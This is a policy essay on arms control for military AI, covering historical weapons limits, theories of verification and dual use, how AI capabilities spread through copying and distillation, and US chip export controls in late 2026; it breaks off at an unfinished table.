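In August 1914 French troops tried tear gas grenades, which had little effect. Germany then fired shells filled with irritants, which also failed. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. Germany argued that the declaration covered only projectiles. A semi-official defence in a Cologne newspaper, reported in *Defence of Use of Gas*, compared the gas with floodwater, which armies had long used to drive defenders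 from their positions. As Hansard (1915) records, a British minister conceded that the declaration mentioned only projectiles, but said that its purpose was obviously to prevent the spread of gas. Britain released chlorine a few months later, and both sides were soon firing gas shells.

Better wording would probably not have prevented this. Germany had used gas shells before Ypres. Both sides wanted to break the stalemate and did not know that gas would fail to do so. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead.

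In the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but hardly used gas against one another on the battlefield. A 1925 protocol had made the limit clearer by banning the use of gas however an army released it. But the main difference was that governments now knew gas would not decide a battle and that the enemy would retaliate. Japan used gas against China, which had none to retaliate with. The limit on gas worked much better once the weapon was mature, which counts against the claim that early limits are easier to keep.

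### Submarines

At a conference in 1899, Russia proposed a ban on submarines. Britain, Germany, Japan, Italy and Denmark were willing to vote for one if every state agreed. France, which was already building submarines, said they were for defence, and the Netherlands and others considered them the rightful weapon of small countries. A commission voted ten to nine in favour of the ban, but this was far from unanimous and the ban was never adopted. By 1917 Germany was using submarines to try to starve Britain out of the war. It is hard to imagine the two countries agreeing to a ban by then, so the 1899 vote is good evidence that agreement is easier before states know who will benefit. But a few states with a clear interest in the weapon were enough to block a ban.

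Submarines were already a proven weapon when Britain again proposed banning them at the Washington conference of 1921–22, and France again opposed the ban. Governments instead agreed that submarines had to follow the rules for surface warships, and they reaffirmed this in 1930 and 1936. Under these rules, before sinking a merchant ship, a submarine had to give warning and make sure the crew were safe.

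But a submarine depends on stealth and has no room for another ship's crew. In the First World War Britain had armed its merchant ships and told them to ram submarines, so surfacing to give a warning could be suicidal. In September 1939 Hitler ordered his navy to follow the rules, but within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on some merchant ships, including those that used their radios when stopped. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

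After four years of wartime experience, governments knew what submarines could do, but they still wrote rules that submarine crews could hardly follow. By the time governments had gained that knowledge, too many navies wanted submarines.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

When the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, the United States and the Soviet Union had the warheads and the rockets to put them there, but neither had done so. Both had said in 1963 they did not intend to, and the UN General Assembly had welcomed their statements. The treaty therefore put an existing political commitment into law.

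The ban met most of Scharre and Lamberth's criteria. Orbital weapons could be destabilising, and missiles on the ground or in submarines could already reach the same targets. The line between what was allowed and what was banned was clear, and only two countries' cooperation really mattered. The Soviet Union deployed a missile that would fly part of an orbit, but the United States did not treat this as a violation. No country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit. The value of such weapons may be changing, though. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied.

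### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies could probably have built lasers that permanently blinded soldiers, and in 1995 a Chinese company was advertising one. That year the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol banning lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The ban applies even if blinding is not a weapon's "sole combat function", which avoids the kind of gap that the word "sole" left in the gas declaration.

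Lamberth and Scharre think it helped that the ban covers a laser's purpose instead of its power, because the rule still applies when the technology changes. The protocol also allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, so armies gave up little. Lamberth and Scharre say no army has fielded a laser designed to blind permanently. But a laser's purpose is hard to inspect, because one that dazzles a soldier at a distance may blind him at close range. The ban therefore depends on armies not much wanting the weapon.

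Lamberth and Scharre list other early limits that succeeded, including those on military bases in Antarctica, nuclear weapons on the seabed and the use of the environment as a weapon. They also count the limit on biological weapons, which is generous given the Soviet Union's secret programme. Most of these limits covered things that had little military value or had good substitutes, so it is hard to tell how much the timing helped. The submarine vote and the first balloon ban suggest that acting early makes a limit easier to agree, but the fate of the balloon and gas declarations gives little reason to think that it makes a limit easier to keep.

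### Which uses of AI are still at an early stage?

Some autonomous functions were fielded long ago, so it is too late to limit them beforehand. Warships have carried guns that can automatically detect and shoot at incoming missiles since about 1980, and the Israeli Harpy drone can search an area for a radar transmitter and dive into it. In Ukraine, some drones can finish an attack by themselves after jamming cuts the link to their operator. Other uses of AI are not known to have reached any armed force. The table gives rough judgements.

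| Use | In service? | Military value | Is there a clear line? | Could a rival check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones that finish an attack after losing contact | Yes | High | No | Poorly |
| Software that recommends targets to officers | Yes | High | No | No |
| Large swarms that choose which people to attack | Not known | Probably high | Partly | Poorly |
| AI that decides to launch nuclear weapons | Not known | Low | Yes | No |

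A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons most resembles the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Only the nine nuclear-armed states would have to join, and they would give up little that their commanders want. They could not check whether their rivals were complying, which would defeat a limit on something states badly wanted but matters less here.

The prospects for limiting swarms are worse. Scharre and Lamberth suggested in 2022 that states worried about swarms of small drones designed to kill people could ban all small armed drones, because outsiders can see a drone's size but not its software. Russia and Ukraine have since built small armed drones by the million, and both armies depend on them. In 2022 the ban might have counted as early, but it would now take away one of the main weapons of a major war.

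Another option is to copy the protocol on blinding lasers and ban weapons designed to choose human targets without human approval. But armies that give up blinding lasers can still use dazzlers, whereas the substitute for autonomous drones is worse because it relies on radio links that the enemy can jam. An autonomous weapon's purpose also depends partly on its software, which its owner can change in an update.

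The elements that experts drafted in Geneva carry a different risk. They require human control and judgement, so, like the submarine rules, they would let armed forces use a weapon only under conditions that may be hard to meet in combat. If an attack by hundreds of drones leaves an officer a few seconds to judge each target, obeying the rule could mean losing the battle.

Scharre and Lamberth note that many armed forces regard AI as "game-changing", which makes them reluctant to rule out particular uses. They expect these views to become more realistic with experience, but by then the forces may depend on AI too much to give it up. Armies before the First World War were in a similar position with gas, but gas turned out to be easy to do without.

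### AI's pace and diplomacy's

One common measure of AI progress is the length of the software tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), both estimate that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold during the two-year Geneva mandate, for example from one hour to eight working days. With a doubling time of seven months, closer to the average since 2019, it would grow about elevenfold.

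This measure covers software work, not military power. An army also needs explosives, batteries, radio links and trained soldiers, and none of these improves 64-fold in two years. The measure is also uncertain for the strongest models. METR, the American research organisation that developed it, considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Even so, negotiators who wrote a technical threshold into their text at the start of the mandate might well find it out of date by the end. A rule against letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would stay relevant much longer, because it does not depend on how capable the AI is.

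Governments could also use instruments that are quicker than treaties. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, recommends political commitments for AI, partly because they are easier to adjust when technology changes. She would use them to rule out the most destabilising uses, such as cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons, without trying to stop states from developing the technology. The balloon ban of 1899 had some of this flexibility because it lasted only five years, and the leading air powers declined to renew it once aircraft became useful.

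## Why are dual-use technologies harder to limit?

Rivals who want a limit usually want to check that the other side is keeping it, but inspections thorough enough to show that a state is complying may also show its rival how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Dual use makes the problem worse because inspectors must look more closely to tell military work from civilian work, and they may see much more of the country while they do so.

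### Transparency against security

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. In principle, rivals could negotiate whatever outcome an arms race would produce and save the money. Their failure to do so is usually explained by each side's expectation that the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse to let inspectors go anywhere they like, since a state can prove its compliance this way.

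Their model has two states. B may arm, and A tries to find out whether it has. Each period runs as follows:

1. A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing, or stops bargaining and attacks or builds up its own forces.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to pay for new weapons. The attempt may fail.
4. A may detect the attempt, and is more likely to do so if B is open.

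If A catches B arming, it withdraws its generous offers and the two return to an arms race or war. In simplified notation, a deal without inspections can hold if:

d[p + q(1 − p)]S ≥ dpG − c

As before, d is the discount factor. The chance that B's attempt to arm succeeds within one period is p, and the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded is q. S is the total value the two states save by keeping the deal. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than after being caught, and c is the cost of trying to get them. The left side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

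Suppose d is 0.95, S is 1, G is 5 and c is 0.2. If B has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, A needs at least a 21 per cent chance of detecting the attempt. If B's chance is 20 per cent, A needs at least a 74 per cent chance. These numbers are only illustrative, but dual use makes limits harder because a country that can convert civilian factories quickly is more likely to succeed (a higher p), and its rival is less likely to detect the attempt (a lower q) when the military work looks civilian.

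If A's spies and satellites cannot detect cheating reliably enough, B has to let inspectors in. But inspectors may also learn where B's forces are weak. If A needs a 74 per cent chance of detection, but any access that gave it more than 60 per cent would reveal so much that A would do better to attack than to keep the deal, no deal is possible. If the negotiators found a less revealing way to inspect, so that B could safely allow 80 per cent, any level between 74 and 80 would work.

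The model implies that a deal is always possible when openness carries no military risk, however tempting it is to cheat. That seems too strong, because Germany turned down Churchill's naval holiday and the Reagan administration turned down the Soviet test halt, although compliance was easy to see in both cases. The model assumes that both states know what a race would cost and how it would probably end, but governments may disagree about this, and each may expect to win. The trade-off between transparency and security therefore explains why rivals who want a limit fail to agree on one better than it explains why some rivals don't want one.

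### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory in three settings, whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over the past two centuries.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect his own life. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

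Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing this danger, and almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with his security. The obstruction is good evidence that Iraq took the danger seriously, because it turned out to have no such weapons to hide at those sites. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

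Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships were hard to hide, so spies could check the naval treaties without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from commercial planes to bombers, and France insisted on inspections for any limit on air or land forces. Britain refused. Its navy warned that inspectors would discover how low some British stocks had fallen, and ministers feared that France would then doubt Britain's promise to protect it from Germany. American officials worried that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

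The CIA warned as early as 1951 that a more thorough search for Soviet weapons would expose more American secrets if the United States had to accept a similar search. During negotiations on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections of their own plants either.

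A later American proposal opened only one production plant to inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman's appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, one Soviet plant made both a missile the treaty would ban and a similar-looking one it would allow. The Americans devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of the permitted one. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence.

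Better satellites and other sensors can also help by reducing the need for inspectors. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state had complied and keep everything else secret. But both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's use of the inspectors in Iraq gives governments a reason to distrust it.

### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) tries to explain which technologies make this trade-off worst. Every modern arms control agreement has limited something with at least some civilian use, so dual use alone cannot make agreement impossible. The paper separates dual use into distinguishability and integration.

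Distinguishability, the ease of telling military from civilian use, has four attributes:

- Physical properties. A warship has heavy guns and armour that a freighter lacks, while a dangerous microbe may look the same in a weapons laboratory and a medical one.
- Development path. It is easier to tell what a factory is for if the military version needs different equipment and production methods.
- Deployment pattern. Armed forces may keep the technology in different places, or operate it differently, from civilian users.
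- Speed of conversion. If turning a civilian product into a weapon takes years, rivals have time to notice.

Integration is the spread of a technology through the armed forces and the economy. It depends on pervasiveness, meaning the range and depth of the technology's uses, and on marginal cost, because technologies that are cheap to make and deploy tend to spread. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately. For example, armies use artillery for many tasks, but its main civilian use is to set off avalanches before they become dangerous.

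States need more intrusive checks when a technology's military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart (low distinguishability), and those checks are more dangerous when the technology is widely used in both the military and the civilian economy (high integration). Suppose two rivals ban armed drones but allow civilian ones. Inspectors would have to visit ordinary drone factories, where they might learn how many military drones the country could build in a war, which factories to bomb first, and how a successful company makes its power systems.

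The theory makes four predictions:

| | Niche | Widely used |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects; checking is easy and reveals little | Modest prospects; states watch from outside or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects; states accept intrusive inspections of a narrow activity | Worst prospects; states need inspections that they cannot safely allow |

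Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination a "dead zone".

### The record of 24 technologies

To test this, they tried to identify every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a vehicle for weapons, since about 1760, and found 24. They counted some more than once because the technology had changed so much, giving 29 episodes. For each episode, they judged distinguishability and integration, then examined whether states reached an agreement, how states planned to verify it, and what had worried the negotiators.

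| Kind of technology | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, niche | 2 | Limits on long-range missiles and on nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Hard to distinguish, niche | 6 | Agreements on chemical, nuclear and early biological technology; none on early rockets, early rifles or hypersonic vehicles |
| Easy to distinguish, widely used | 16 | Limits in many cases, usually checked from outside or through restricted inspections |
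| Hard to distinguish, widely used | 5 | No agreement except on biological weapons |

The five episodes in the dead zone are cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement among them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections and which the Soviet Union secretly violated. This case supports the theory's claim about checking, but it also shows that states sometimes sign agreements they cannot check.

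Drones became harder to limit as their civilian market grew. In 1987 governments agreed to restrict exports of large drones. Until 2006 military and intelligence agencies operated almost all drones, and civilians had nothing like the Predator, an American long-range drone. That year the American aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence. Cheap civilian models then multiplied, and armed forces could use many of them with few changes. By 2012 the export rules covered only about 7 per cent of drone systems, and no new agreement followed. Limits may therefore be easier to reach before a civilian market develops, even if armed forces already have the weapon.

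### Rockets

Long-range rockets were harder to limit in the 1950s and early 1960s, when the same rocket could carry a nuclear warhead or a satellite, than they were later. A modified Soviet missile launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and modified American Atlas missiles carried early astronauts. American intelligence reported in 1962 that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared rockets and launch sites.

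In 1964 the United States proposed freezing American and Soviet missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing numbers. Either country could have hidden missiles among its space rockets, so under the plan inspectors would visit the factories that made both and examine space rockets before launch. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials also worried privately that inspectors would learn about the design of American warheads.

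By the early 1970s, the two kinds of rocket had become easy to tell apart. Armed forces kept missiles in hardened underground silos, ready to fire at short notice. Space rockets had grown larger, and engineers fuelled them on open launch pads during days of preparation. In 1972 the two governments signed the SALT I agreements, which limited missile launchers without inspections.

The two studies, both co-written by Vaynman, explain this success differently. Coe and Vaynman credit the spread of spy satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the United States had already identified the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962 and still could not tell which were military. A 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the improvement in monitoring to changes in the rockets and their bases. The explanations are compatible, since satellites could count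 silos only once missiles were in silos. The negotiators also chose to cap launchers, which satellites could see, instead of the missiles themselves.

### Anti-satellite weapons

Military and civilian space technology became harder to tell apart at about the same time. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide a bomb in orbit. The United States could therefore accept the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. During the 1970s both countries developed spacecraft that could approach and dock with others, which meant that a craft able to repair a satellite could also sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses also came to depend on satellites for many more purposes.

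The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first talks, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused because they considered it civilian, but could not find a way to prove it would never attack a satellite. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, because some systems built for other purposes could destroy satellites. It added that inspections might reveal sensitive information about American space systems.

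Poor relations alone do not explain the failure. The first talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1979 the same governments signed SALT II, a further limit on missiles and bombers. During the last round, they agreed to detailed inspections of intermediate-range missiles.

But a government that dislikes a proposal has reason to exaggerate how hard it would be to verify. A ban on anti-satellite weapons, for example, might have restricted the programme Reagan launched in 1983 to develop missile defences, some of them in space. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse. Public complaints about verification are therefore weaker evidence than private ones. The theory is best supported by the first talks, when American officials admitted among themselves that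 verification would be extremely difficult.

### Nuclear material

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. American intelligence warned in 1963 that the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme looked almost the same as those of a peaceful one. Yet the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 led many countries to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty let them produce nuclear material but not turn it into weapons, and inspectors checked that they did not divert it.

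Vaynman and Volpe think countries could accept nuclear inspections because nuclear technology is niche. Inspecting a reactor reveals very little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West Germany feared that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal its nuclear technology, but it raised no wider military concern. It also saw a benefit, since inspections could show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

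This explains how the inspections could be acceptable better than it explains why states joined the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so they pressed other countries to join and offered some of them concessions. The treaty did not require the superpowers to accept the inspections themselves, so it is a weak precedent for two rivals inspecting each other.

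### How much the study can show

The scores depend on judgement because researchers using the codebook decide which attributes matter most for each technology and then choose "high" or "low". Two careful researchers could disagree about a borderline case, and one different score can move a technology into another part of the table.

Some combinations also have very few episodes. Only two episodes involve technologies that are both niche and easy to distinguish, and both come mainly from the rivalry between the same two superpowers. Rockets, space technology and biotechnology each appear twice, so the 29 episodes are not all independent. Some are weak tests of the theory. For example, defeated countries could hardly refuse the limits that victors imposed on airships and railcars.

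The predictions of "modest prospects" are also easy to satisfy. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe count the failed freeze of 1964 as strong support because states needed inspections but could not agree on them. In their article, they also count the successful nuclear treaty as support because states did agree on inspections. The dead zone prediction is harder to satisfy because a well-verified agreement there would count against it.

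Politics is the largest complication. Vaynman and Volpe study the effect of technology with other factors held equal, but in practice those factors vary. The 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles than the United States. By SALT I the two were closer to parity, so the Soviet Union might have been more willing to agree even if missiles and space rockets had still looked alike. The theory is more useful for identifying the problems negotiators will face than for predicting whether they will succeed.

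### Where military AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They argue that military and civilian systems will look alike from the outside and that any signs of military purpose will be hidden in their code. AI will also support so many weapons and products that states will not let rivals examine it. They call the resulting obstacles to international control "insurmountable".

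That prediction is plausible for much of AI, but Vaynman and Volpe's data do not test it, because they cover complete weapons and weapon platforms, not components or means of production. In a quick separate exercise in their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They excluded such items from the main study partly because states have seldom wanted to limit them, so counting the lack of agreements would have made the theory look stronger than it is.

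AI also has several layers, which may belong in different places. The table below applies the codebook to four examples, including a loitering munition (a drone that circles an area and then dives into a target). Vaynman and Volpe did not make these placements, and some are debatable.

| Item | Easy to distinguish? | Widely used? | Predicted prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built loitering munition | Yes | By armed forces, not civilians | Modest |
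| Targeting program | No | By armed forces; its methods are also common in civilian AI | Worst |
| General-purpose AI model | No | Yes, in both | Worst |
| Large computing cluster | No | Yes, in both | Worst, if the limit covers only military use |

A purpose-built loitering munition carries a warhead and has no civilian use, so it resembles a cruise missile more than a camera drone. States might limit how many each country has and verify the limit by watching from outside or through restricted inspections. A hobby drone with a grenade attached would fall in the dead zone instead. In practice, so would a limit that applied only to munitions that choose their own targets, because an inspector would have to examine the software. Vaynman and Volpe's measure covers the distinction between military and civilian uses, but negotiators on autonomous weapons also have to distinguish one military use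 from another.

A targeting program is even harder to limit because, like the retrained crop-survey model, it may share most of its parts with civilian software. Someone with access to an army's network could see what the program was for, but might also learn which vehicles it recognised, which it missed and which sensors supplied its pictures. A rival could use that information to hide its forces.

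A general-purpose AI model is especially hard to limit because an army and a hospital can use exactly the same weights. A thorough inspection could also expose the developer's methods and whatever the army had built on the model.

Outsiders can often find a large computing cluster because it needs a big building and a great deal of electricity. But they can't tell from seeing it whether it is training a translation service or a model for finding artillery. Clusters are expensive, like nuclear plants, but one cluster can serve banks, laboratories and an army on the same day, so inspecting it could reveal much more than inspecting a reactor would.

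States could avoid having to distinguish civilian from military uses by limiting all large computing clusters. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar idea for the interwar years, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles to stop one another from building mechanised armies. Violations would have been easier to spot, but every country would have had to give up cars and lorries. A cap on computing would be less drastic, but it would still restrict medicine and business, and states would need some way to monitor the chips.

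Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour where capability is too hard to check, as in the 2022 pledge on anti-satellite tests. They accept that states would learn of a violation only after the damage was done. With AI, states might not learn of it even then, because a drone strike leaves much the same wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target.

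## What changes when a capability can be copied?

Copying undermines the usual method of arms control, which is to limit how many of something a state may own. A state that wants a thousand more tanks has to build them, and its rival can count them as they leave the factory. But if it has one copy of an AI model, it can have a thousand within days, and satellites won't detect the difference. Copying also lets a capability reach countries and groups that never agreed to a limit.

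### Tanks, fissile material and model weights

The table compares a tank fleet, a stock of fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium in nuclear bombs) and a file of model weights.

| | Tank fleet | Fissile material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another unit | Millions of dollars | High; needs enrichment plants or reactors | Almost nothing |
| Can an inspector count it? | Yes | Yes, by weight, with small errors | No; copies are identical and could be anywhere |
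| Can the owner prove destruction? | Yes, by cutting up tanks in front of inspectors | Largely, by diluting uranium under supervision | No |
| Can anyone recall it once it has spread? | Sometimes; a supplier can also withhold spare parts | Sometimes, if the holder agrees | No |
| Who can hold it? | Most armies | Roughly two dozen states in any quantity | Anyone with a disk, though running it takes chips |

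Some openly released models have reached a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a model of that size takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many offices have, could send it abroad in a little over two hours.

Fissile material is also easy to hide, but states have found ways to account for it. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into reactor fuel under American monitoring. After South Africa gave up its six bombs, inspectors compared the uranium it declared with the enrichment plant's records. Such checks work because enrichment uses enough ore, electricity and equipment to leave traces. Training a large model also leaves traces, but copying the finished model leaves almost none, so a government could delete a targeting model in front of inspectors and keep another copy.

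### How capability spreads

Copying a capability from a published description is cheaper than developing it independently. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained R1, a model that works through problems step by step, and within weeks other groups had reproduced parts of the method on smaller models. Some companies now disclose less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. But companies cannot withdraw methods they have already published, and employees who change jobs take their knowledge of unpublished methods with them.

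Developers can also release the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described turning Llama into a military chatbot, although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The true lag may well be longer. Epoch AI compares the average gap in ability to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. For cyber capabilities, which are of military interest, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

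*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers cannot study in advance. It adds that private tests might exaggerate the lag, because researchers often run open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. A lag of four to eight months seems a reasonable estimate. If so, an army with no AI laboratory could download for free roughly what the leading companies had less than a year earlier.

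Companies that release open models catch up partly through their own research, but some of their progress may come from distillation, which copies a model's behaviour without its file. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the answers include the reasoning, the new model can learn the steps as well as the results. The strong model's owner may be unable to tell this apart from ordinary paid use.

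OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. In the spring of 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Dodge and Hochberg write that DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained on the outputs of Western models, but cite no evidence. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but conceded that web pages it collected contained some.

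The Chinese government has long rejected accusations of technology theft. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that when Washington tightened its chip rules in November 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused it of stretching the definition of national security and abusing export controls. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute over distillation. Two models can give similar answers because one copied the other or because both learned from the same websites, and each side has an interest in promoting its own version.

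A rival that stole a model's weights would have the whole model. Meta's first Llama model leaked onto the internet in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. No government seems to be publicly known to have stolen a leading closed model, but a spy agency that succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret. The United States has dropped its export control on model weights, which it had never enforced, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Stealing weights is still a crime, but the main American controls are on hardware.

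### What a copy leaves out

Someone who copies a model still needs chips to run it. Nvidia's H200 AI chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model nearly fills a server with eight of them. An army that wanted to analyse video from thousands of drones at once would need many such servers. Hardware is much less of an obstacle for models that run on the drones themselves, because they have to be small enough for a cheap processor.

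A general model also lacks operational data, as the crop-survey model did. An army has to collect its own, such as infrared pictures of a rival's missile launchers under nets. A thief who stole a finished targeting model, however, would get much of what it had learned from that data. An army also needs officers who know when the model tends to be wrong, and radios, software and procedures that get its results to the right unit in time.

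How a military organises and trains to use a technology can matter more than the technology itself. In 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many French tanks had better guns and armour. But the Germans had put radios in their tanks and concentrated them in divisions trained to move fast, and France fell in six weeks. A state that copied a model might similarly remain years behind a rival that had practised with it. The rival's advantage is least secure for uses that need little practice, such as finding flaws in software.

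### Restraint when others can copy

If followers depend on copying, a leader that holds back slows them down too. Foreign developers would have no stronger answers to distil, no new weights to steal and fewer methods to read about if American companies stopped training stronger models. In 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public to keep hackers from exploiting it. This probably had some of the same effect, because outsiders could not collect the model's answers to distil.

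This weakens the argument that any American pause would hand the lead to China. The extent depends on how heavily Chinese developers rely on American work, and the dispute over distillation shows that outsiders know little about this. The people most convinced that China copies on a large scale, such as Dodge and Hochberg, have the most reason to expect an American pause to slow China as well.

A limit that binds only two states is easy for others to undo. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train models to choose human targets. A company in a third country could still download an open image-recognition model, retrain it on its own photographs and publish the result for any militia to use. A few outsiders could add only as many tanks as their factories could build, but one published model can be copied any number of times. If ten developers outside the agreement each had an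 independent 5 per cent chance of releasing such a model in a given year, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one did. With twenty developers, the chance would be 64 per cent.

The two governments share an interest in preventing this. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said in May 2026 that they would work on a protocol to ensure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", TAG24 reports. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar interest when they pressed other countries to accept nuclear inspections. But to act on the shared interest in AI, Beijing would have to restrain its own companies, which release many of the strongest open models.

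Copying does little to undermine some limits, such as a promise by the nuclear powers to keep AI away from the decision to launch their nuclear missiles. A militia that downloads a model still has no such missiles to launch.

### American chip controls in December 2026

Short of sabotage, the main way to slow a rival is to deny it inputs it cannot copy. Advanced chips are the obvious choice because only a few factories, most in Taiwan, can make them. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since 2022.

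Until January 2026, American officials presumed that they would refuse a licence to export any powerful AI chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Exporters must show that the sales will not delay orders from American customers, and that shipments to China and Macau do not exceed half of what those customers receive. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen remote users.

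Few H200s reached China at first. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import some, but required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. By then, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

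Chinese companies could also use better chips without importing them, by renting computing time abroad. American rules kept them from buying the most advanced chips but did not clearly prohibit such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

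A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from some twenty other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also covers data centres that train a model themselves and give it to a Chinese customer, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

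The rule may not survive in this form. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that the new rule appears to expand the bureau's powers without that law. The firm also sees signs of a split within the government, because the bureau's announcement said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule.

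| What a Chinese company might want | American rule | In practice |
|---|---|---|
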